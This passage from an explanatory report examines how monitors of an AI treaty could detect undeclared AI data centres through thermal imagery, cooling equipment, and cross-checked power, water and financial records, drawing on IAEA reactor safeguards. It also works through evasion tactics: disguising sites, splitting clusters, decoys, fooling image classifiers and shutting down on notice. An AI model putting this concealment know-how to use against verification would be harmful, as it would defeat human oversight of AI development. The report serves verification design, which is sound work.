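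Steel furnaces and cement kilns stand out in thermal images. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu plans to use such images to monitor steel and cement plants. A cold kiln beside a row of warm coolers would be suspicious, but one image would not be enough to show a disguise, since kilns also shut down for repairs.

Some factories are harder to tell apart from data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten list chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants among the industries with a constant electrical load, and many such plants also have large cooling towers. A monitor would need an engineer's estimate of how much cooling the process requires, which varies from plant to plant, so the goods shipped from the site would be better evidence than its heat.

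Teague et al. concede that a data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building may be easier to detect, once built, than one on the seabed.

### Power stations and heating networks

A large power station can hide the heat of a data center almost completely. The Younggwang nuclear station rejects about 12 GW and warms its cooling water by 6 to 9 °C. A 100 MW data center using the same water would warm it by only another 0.05 to 0.08 °C. A smaller station would hide less. If a gas-fired station rejects 300 MW through its cooling system, a 100 MW data center adds a third to that load, and the station would have noticeably more coolers than its turbines need.

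Shutdowns provide a better test than normal operation. A reactor usually stops for several weeks every 18 to 24 months to refuel, and its heat output falls to around 10 MW within days. If the site still rejected 100 MW, that would need another explanation. The test works best at a station with one reactor, because a station with several usually refuels them at different times.

A heating network can use the heat, but mostly in winter. If a home uses 12 megawatt-hours of heat a year, a steady 100 MW could in principle supply 73,000 homes. But if their summer demand is a fifth of the yearly average, they take only 20 MW in July, and the other 80 MW has to go elsewhere. A monitor could look for coolers that are warm in July at a plant whose operator claims to sell all its heat. Even then, the plant might be an ordinary data center that openly sells some of its heat, like the one under Helsinki.

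### Ordinary data centers

A commercial data center is the hardest cover story to disprove from heat alone. It can have the same substation, generators and coolers as an AI site, and it also runs day and night. Its load may fall somewhat when its users are asleep, but so may the load of an AI site that answers questions from the public.

AI racks use much more power than ordinary server cabinets, but the difference may not be visible from outside the building. For 100 MW of computing, an operator needs 10,000 ordinary cabinets at 10 kilowatts each, or about 770 AI racks at 130 kilowatts each. If each ordinary cabinet needs 3 square meters, including its share of the aisles, the hall produces 3.3 kilowatts of heat per square meter. A building full of AI racks should produce more, but Colossus 2 at first had cooling for only about 2.2 kilowatts per square meter, presumably because the computers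 filled only part of the warehouse. The warehouse covered about 93,000 square meters, and in August 2025 SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers there, enough for roughly 200 MW.

Recognizing a building as a data center also may not reveal what chips it holds or who uses them. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used aerial images with 3-centimeter detail to confirm the addresses of hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that cloud companies run. The check works because these companies repeat standard designs, but the same design can hold web servers or AI chips. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site would sometimes not show who uses it, because AI companies often rent computing under secret arrangements.

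Heat is least useful for detecting a small undeclared cluster inside a large declared site, so a monitor would have to get inside or find documents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests adapting the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of design information verification to check that AI data centers have no hidden rooms for undeclared clusters. It also suggests using records from companies that supply data centers with specialized components other than chips.

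### Detectability at three sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten trace how a site's cooling equipment changes as the site shrinks. Their figures refer to commercial buildings in the United States.

| H100-equivalents | Heat | Cooling equipment they expect | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, for a building of about 2,000 m² | rare on a building this small |
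| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | two to six small units with outdoor condensers, for a 12-meter container | similar packaged units on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

The case for detecting the largest of these sites rests partly on a survey by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). EIA's *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024) reports that in 2018 about 43% of commercial buildings larger than 200,000 square feet (18,600 square meters) had a cooling tower, compared with about 3% of smaller ones. EIA withheld individual buildings' answers from its public data because a visible tower could help someone identify a building.

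From this, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that without deliberate concealment, sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to detect below that. With active concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They expect the same limits for aircraft and drones, which take sharper pictures but still see only the outside.

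The heat from 10,000 H100-equivalents depends so much on the type of chip that a limit on what satellites can find is easier to state in megawatts.

### How firm the 10 MW line is

Towers on small buildings are more common than the 3% figure suggests. EIA finds that 3% of all commercial buildings in the United States have towers, or roughly 177,000 of about 5.9 million. The survey also doesn't distinguish small towers from large ones. Cooling relative to building size is a better clue. Rejecting 10 MW from a building of 2,000 square meters means 5 kilowatts per square meter, perhaps 30 to 50 times what an office's air conditioning handles. But this clue disappears if the computers occupy part of a much larger building.

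A lack of cooling towers is weak evidence of a site's size, since operators choose between wet and dry cooling mainly by weighing water use against electricity use. Colossus 2 reached an estimated 946 MW of IT power with air-cooled condensers and chillers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* gives 369 MW for another site with air-cooled condensers, while Google's Omaha site, which uses towers, is smaller at 237 MW.

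At 10 MW, even an air-cooled site might not look unusual. The chillers at Colossus 2 handle about 1.7 MW each, so a 10 MW site would need six, or a few more with spares. A large hospital could plausibly have a similar row of chillers. Evaporative cooling equipment can be smaller still. One fan on the Omaha towers serves about 15 MW, so a 10 MW site does not necessarily have the large array that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

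The 10 MW threshold comes from a single study of an image classifier, published by the researcher Joshua Clymer in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Since none of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, we cannot tell from these results where in that range detection starts to fail. The classifier may also miss some sites above 10 MW, since even one that finds 30 sites out of 30 could still have a true miss rate as high as about 10%. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

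### Splitting a cluster

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could be ten sites of 10 MW each, a hundred of 1 MW or a thousand of 0.1 MW. The total heat stays the same, but each site becomes less conspicuous. On the other hand, a monitor has more sites to find. If each of n sites has the same independent chance p of discovery, then

chance that all of them stay hidden = (1 − p)^n

If each of a hundred sites has a 3% chance of being found, the chance that all stay hidden is about 5%. With a thousand sites, a 0.3% chance for each gives the same result. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which is unlikely to be fully true because sites that look alike may all escape the same search. Finding one site leaves the rest running, although its suppliers and staff could lead investigators to others.

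Splitting also makes training harder, because the sites have to exchange data over long distances. Epoch AI expects companies to keep training in single data centers for now, partly because links between sites add points of failure. A state that wanted to hide a cluster might accept the delays from exchanging data between sites. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods that need less communication will make small sites more useful, and that better chips will fit more computing into each site.

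### Why most alarms would be false

The earlier example of screening 500,000 industrial buildings produced mostly false alarms, and a much shorter list does not solve the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW. Suppose a monitor screens 20,000 sites, 5 of which are hidden AI data centers, with a method that detects 90% of the hidden ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

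correct alarms = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alarms = 19,995 × 0.02 ≈ 400

Only about 1 alarm in 90 would be correct. Inspectors visiting 20 sites a year would need about 20 years to check every alarm.

A false alarm rate of 2% is also optimistic if the list includes many ordinary data centers. By the same estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centers are above 10 MW. If 800 of them were on the list and the monitor could not tell them from AI sites by their heat, they would all set off alarms, bringing the total to about 1,200. The monitor could cross declared data centers off the list, but only after confirming what they compute.

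Searches for methane leaks have run into the same problem. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) tested software that looks for methane plumes in images from EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. In 20,000 images where NASA expected very few plumes, 1,158 detections remained unconfirmed after the researchers set aside the plausible emissions. They treat this number as an upper limit on false alarms, since some of the plumes may be real. A search for data centers could easily do worse, because methane absorbs light at particular wavelengths that the software can look for, and a warm cooler has no comparable signature.

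A second, independent test would leave far fewer false alarms to inspect. If it confirms 80% of the real sites and clears 95% of the false alarms, 3.6 correct alarms and 20 false ones remain, and inspectors could check them all in little more than a year. But both tests may be wrong about the same site. A commercial data center looks like an AI site in both a photograph and a thermal image, so adding the thermal image would clear few of the false alarms that commercial data centers cause.

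### Decoys

A decoy is a harmless site made to look like a real target. Warm equipment there can waste a monitor's time, but a decoy cannot remove heat from the real site. A decoy that rejects 10 MW of heat uses 87,600 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs about $4.4 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Decoy coolers with no heat load are cheaper but should look cold in a thermal image. SynMax, which sells monitoring of energy and industrial sites, flew a thermal camera over a new 50 MW data center in Vineland, New Jersey, with a reported start date of October 2025. The rooftop coolers were in place but uniformly cold, and SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running. The building was a real construction project, and SynMax has an interest in promoting its method, but the same check could expose such a decoy.

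The next table adds 100 decoys to the earlier example and assumes that all of them pass every test.

| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4.5 | 400 | 1.1% |
| One test, with decoys | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Two tests | 3.6 | 20 | 15% |
| Two tests, with decoys | 3.6 | 120 | 2.9% |

Decoys hinder a careful search much more than a crude one. A crude search already flags so many ordinary buildings by mistake that decoys hardly affect it, but a careful search would otherwise leave inspectors with a short list of sites.

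Someone could also try to mislead the software that screens satellite images. Research has shown that small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Changes to a building's appearance might have the same effect, but they would not alter the heat it rejects, and they might not fool a person or a different kind of sensor.

Nobody appears to have published a thermal or optical test of cover stories or decoys at data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten say their own paper does not investigate active concealment enough. The detection and false alarm rates in these examples are therefore assumptions. A trial could measure them by giving analysts unlabeled thermal and optical images of mines, factories and data centers and counting how often they pick out the AI sites.

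## How could heat, water and power records be checked against each other?

An operator who understates a site's electricity use also has to falsify its heat and water records, because the energy that enters the site must leave it. Inspectors who meter the cooling water can measure the heat to within about 2%. If the records agree, the inspectors know how much power the site uses, but not what its computers are doing.

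### What a false account has to match

Suppose a site with cooling towers declares a load of 60 MW but uses 100 MW. The table gives daily figures for hot weather, when evaporation removes all the heat, and assumes the towers run at four cycles of concentration.

| | At the declared 60 MW | At the actual 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1,440 MWh | 2,400 MWh |
| Water evaporated | 2,160 m³ | 3,600 m³ |
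| Water drained to the sewer | 720 m³ | 1,200 m³ |
| Fresh water supplied | 2,880 m³ | 4,800 m³ |

To hide the extra 40 MW, the operator has to cut the electricity, water and sewer figures by the same 40%. If it cuts only the water supply figure, the site appears to take in 2.4 times as much water as it drains. But a sample of the drained water would be four times as salty as the supply, which would show that the site actually takes in four times as much as it drains.

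Financial records must also match the power used. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the hidden electricity costs $17.5 million a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists financial audits as a possible check. It says an operator could forge the documents, but expects forgery to be harder where employees can safely report it.

Water is the least reliable of these records. On a cool day, the air might absorb 40% of the heat by warming up. The 100 MW site would then evaporate 2,160 cubic meters of water, the same amount the table lists for a 60 MW site. A monitor therefore needs weather data to interpret the water bill. A site with its own wells may have no water bill, and one with dry coolers uses hardly any water.

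Electricity bills can also be incomplete, because a utility's meter doesn't record power that the site generates itself. A gas turbine that is 40% efficient burns 250 MW of gas to produce 100 MW of electricity. That is about 580,000 cubic meters of gas a day, which should appear in the gas supplier's records. The site would reject 250 MW of heat in total, 150 MW of it from the turbine.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can reveal |
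|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter readings | utility or grid operator | energy drawn from the grid, often hour by hour |
| Water and sewer bills | water company | a rough heat load, at sites with cooling towers |
| Water and discharge permits | environmental or water agency | maximum flows and often the type of cooling |
| Equipment orders | manufacturers, buyers and customs offices | number, size and delivery dates of coolers and transformers |
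| Satellite images | satellite companies and governments | which outdoor coolers exist and whether they are warm |

A government that owns the utility and the water company could alter both companies' records to match. Matching records are therefore better evidence when they come from parties that would struggle to coordinate a lie, such as a foreign cooler manufacturer, a satellite company and an inspector with a meter.

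### Measuring heat at an inspected site

Inspectors can measure the heat directly if they put a flow meter in the cooling loop and temperature sensors in the supply and return pipes. Then

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

2,400 kg/s × 4.18 kJ/kg per K × 10 K ≈ 100 MW

If each sensor is good to 0.1 K, the difference between them is good to about 0.14 K (0.1 × √2), or 1.4% of the 10 K rise. Suppose the flow reading is good to 1%. The errors are independent, so they combine to

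√(1.4² + 1²) ≈ 1.7%

For a 100 MW site, this error is 1.7 MW, enough to run about 1,700 H100-equivalents at the usual 1 kW each. The same power would run about 2,000 if the chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, or about 800 if they were as efficient as Horinger's. At half of peak speed, 1,700 H100-equivalents would take a week to reach the 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban. To avoid false accusations, a monitor might ignore any gap below twice the error, or about 3.5 MW, which would leave room for a larger hidden cluster.

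The assumption of 0.1 K is realistic. *Managing Systematic Errors in the NBSR Thermal Power Determination* (2017), a presentation about a research reactor in Maryland, gives the expected uncertainty of the reactor's temperature sensors and transmitters as about 0.2 °F, or 0.11 K. The operators use transmitters from different manufacturers, so a fault in one design is less likely to affect every reading.

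The accuracy depends heavily on how much the water warms. The same instruments would give an error of 3% with a rise of 5 K and 1.2% with a rise of 20 K. Averaging many readings reduces random errors but not errors from faulty calibration. Inspectors can cancel a constant difference between the two sensors by swapping them and averaging the results. They would also need to test the liquid, because a coolant with 25% propylene glycol, like Nvidia's, absorbs about 5% less heat per kilogram than pure water for the same temperature rise. Assuming pure water would therefore cause a larger error than the combined error of the instruments.

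Heat that never passes the meter is a bigger problem. Many AI halls remove some heat by air, which a meter on the chips' liquid loop would not measure. A meter on the main pipes to the outdoor coolers would measure the heat removed by both air and liquid, provided the air handlers use the same facility water. Halls that use outside air have no such pipes, so inspectors would have to measure the air moving through large wall openings, where its speed and temperature vary from place to place.

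A utility's electricity meter is commonly accurate to 0.5% or better, which is more accurate than the heat meter, but the heat meter also registers energy from sources that the electricity meter misses. Before comparing the two, inspectors would subtract the power used by outdoor fans and transformers from the electricity reading, because their heat does not enter the water. If the heat is well above the adjusted electricity figure, the site probably has another power source. If it is well below, either some heat is leaving by another route or some of the power is going to another building.

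### The precedent at research reactors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the same formula to monitor some research reactors. These reactors produce neutrons for experiments, but an operator could also use them to turn uranium into plutonium. The IAEA's 2011 equipment guide describes the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor, which measures water temperature and flow in a reactor's primary cooling loop. From these it calculates the reactor's power and the total energy produced, and inspectors compare the results with the operator's declaration. The method doesn't depend on the reactor's radiation, which changes when operators rearrange the core.

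The monitor's electronics have a backup power supply and sit in a cabinet designed to show signs of tampering. The IAEA tests its unattended systems for at least 90 days before it installs them, and encrypts any data they send to its offices. Its guide gives no accuracy for the power monitor, so the Maryland reactor's figure only suggests what good sensors can do.

The IAEA typically uses such monitors at research reactors that produce more than 25 MW of heat (Curtis, Gitau and colleagues, *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities*, 2013). *Safeguards at research reactors* (Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, 1996) explains that a smaller reactor cannot make 8 kilograms of plutonium in a year, the amount the IAEA treats as significant because it could be enough for a bomb. At that time, only about 10 of the research reactors under IAEA safeguards were above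 25 MW.

A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. A reactor fueled with natural uranium makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces for a day:

25 MW × 365 days × 0.9 g ≈ 8.2 kg

Estimating computing from heat is much less dependable because the ratio between them varies with the chips, so a heat limit for AI sites would need regular revision or a separate inventory of the chips.

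Heat monitoring is also hard to use at some small reactors. Curtis and colleagues say that some reactors of up to 2 MW rely on natural convection and may have no pumped loop to measure, much as a data hall cooled with outside air has no pipes to meter. They expect the cost of developing and maintaining monitoring equipment would probably discourage its use at smaller reactors. The IAEA's *Verifying the Research* (2019) is more positive about the power monitor at reactors that can use it, because inspectors who know how much plutonium a reactor makes can adjust how often they visit.

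A monitor that runs between visits is also harder to evade than a single reading. Under standard safeguards agreements, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection. A data center operator could shut down its computers within minutes of being notified, and an inspector with a thermometer would find cool pipes. A sealed monitor would have recorded the load before the notice and the sudden drop after it. The IAEA can also inspect some sites without warning, but Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm note that the state must still cooperate, for example by granting inspectors multiple-entry visas.

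According to a report from PNNL, an American national laboratory, a state must update a reactor's design information when the reactor's capacity to remove heat increases, and the IAEA then verifies the change. An AI agreement could similarly require states to declare new coolers, and satellite photographs could often confirm these declarations.

### From a warm image to an inspection

A thermal anomaly is heat that a site's declared business does not explain. It can justify an inspection but cannot prove a violation, because most anomalies would be false alarms. Before inspecting, a monitor could ask for the site's electricity and water records. The owner of a real paper mill or bitcoin mine should be able to produce them, along with evidence of what the site makes or earns. If the records are missing or do not explain the heat, inspectors have a specific reason to visit.

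During the visit, inspectors can open the cabinets and identify the chips. An operator can switch off the power quickly but needs much longer to remove the hardware. The 770 or so racks of a 100 MW AI cluster weigh about 1.5 tonnes each, or roughly 1,150 tonnes in total. Removing them all within 24 hours would be difficult and would probably leave traces.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists satellite and aerial images, including infrared, among 15 supplementary methods that it describes as too limited or too easy to evade to verify an agreement alone. The images, along with news reports and social media posts, would help identify sites to inspect. At declared data centers, an undeclared pipe could carry heat past a heat meter, so the design checks mentioned earlier could complement the meter if inspectors looked for hidden pipes as well as hidden rooms.

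The same paper argues that hiding a project from satellites can expose it in other ways, because building underground or disguising a site probably requires more contractors and staff, any of whom might report it. The paper also suggests that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, so that a state could not escape the consequences by keeping inspectors out.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how international nuclear inspectors combine tips from national intelligence agencies with their own information and investigate suspect sites. Earlier inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, which led governments to strengthen them. Likewise, even very accurate heat meters at declared data centers would not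 be enough to detect concealed ones.

Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems. That is encouraging, but they faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and a successful violation might still be unknown.

### What matching records leave open

Suppose an operator honestly declares a 100 MW data center and then uses a tenth of its chips for a banned training run. The electricity, heat and water records would all match the declaration, because the chips use power whether the work is legal or not. The records would also match if the operator had switched to more efficient chips without declaring it.

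*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that power readings may help distinguish developing a model from running one for users, but that they are too coarse to check rules on particular kinds of training. It also proposes putting sensors closer to the chips to record power, temperature and electromagnetic signals. A monitor would compare these readings with the operator's declared work. If that work ran unusually slowly or used more power than it should need, the chips might also have been doing something else.

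These sensors would still leave a margin of error, and covering every chip could take millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

### Who has to agree, and what they give away

Monitors can take satellite images without anyone's consent, and in some countries anyone can read water and discharge permits. Monitors would need the state's cooperation to get most of the other evidence. According to PNNL, the IAEA and the state agree on the inspection measures for each reactor facility in a document called a facility attachment. A similar document for a data center could name the pipes that inspectors may meter and the utility records they may see. To see orders for foreign equipment, inspectors might also need the consent of the manufacturer or its government.

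Operators may object to meters on their cooling pipes, because a mistake during installation could stop the computers. *Reactor monitoring and safeguards using antineutrino detectors* (2008) calls the IAEA's need for access to a reactor's primary loop "quite invasive," although the paper promotes a rival technique. Some ultrasonic flow meters clamp onto the outside of a pipe, so inspectors could install them without opening the loop.

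The data can be sensitive too. A competitor could learn from hourly power readings when a company starts a large training run and how much spare capacity it has. Flow and temperature readings reveal how efficient the cooling is, and equipment orders reveal suppliers and expansion plans. At a military site, power readings might show when activity rises before an operation, and piping plans could help an enemy choose targets. Inspectors could accept daily totals instead of hourly readings, which would protect some of these secrets but make short bursts of undeclared work harder to notice.

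Both sides also have to trust the instruments. The host state may worry that an instrument contains spying or sabotage equipment, and the monitor may worry that the host has tampered with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using simple designs that both sides examine, enclosing the instruments in tamper-evident cases, strictly limiting the data that leave the site, and dismantling a random sample of the instruments.

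States have accepted comparable intrusions before. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But in 2023 he thought states were probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI, because they gave AI's security risks relatively low priority.
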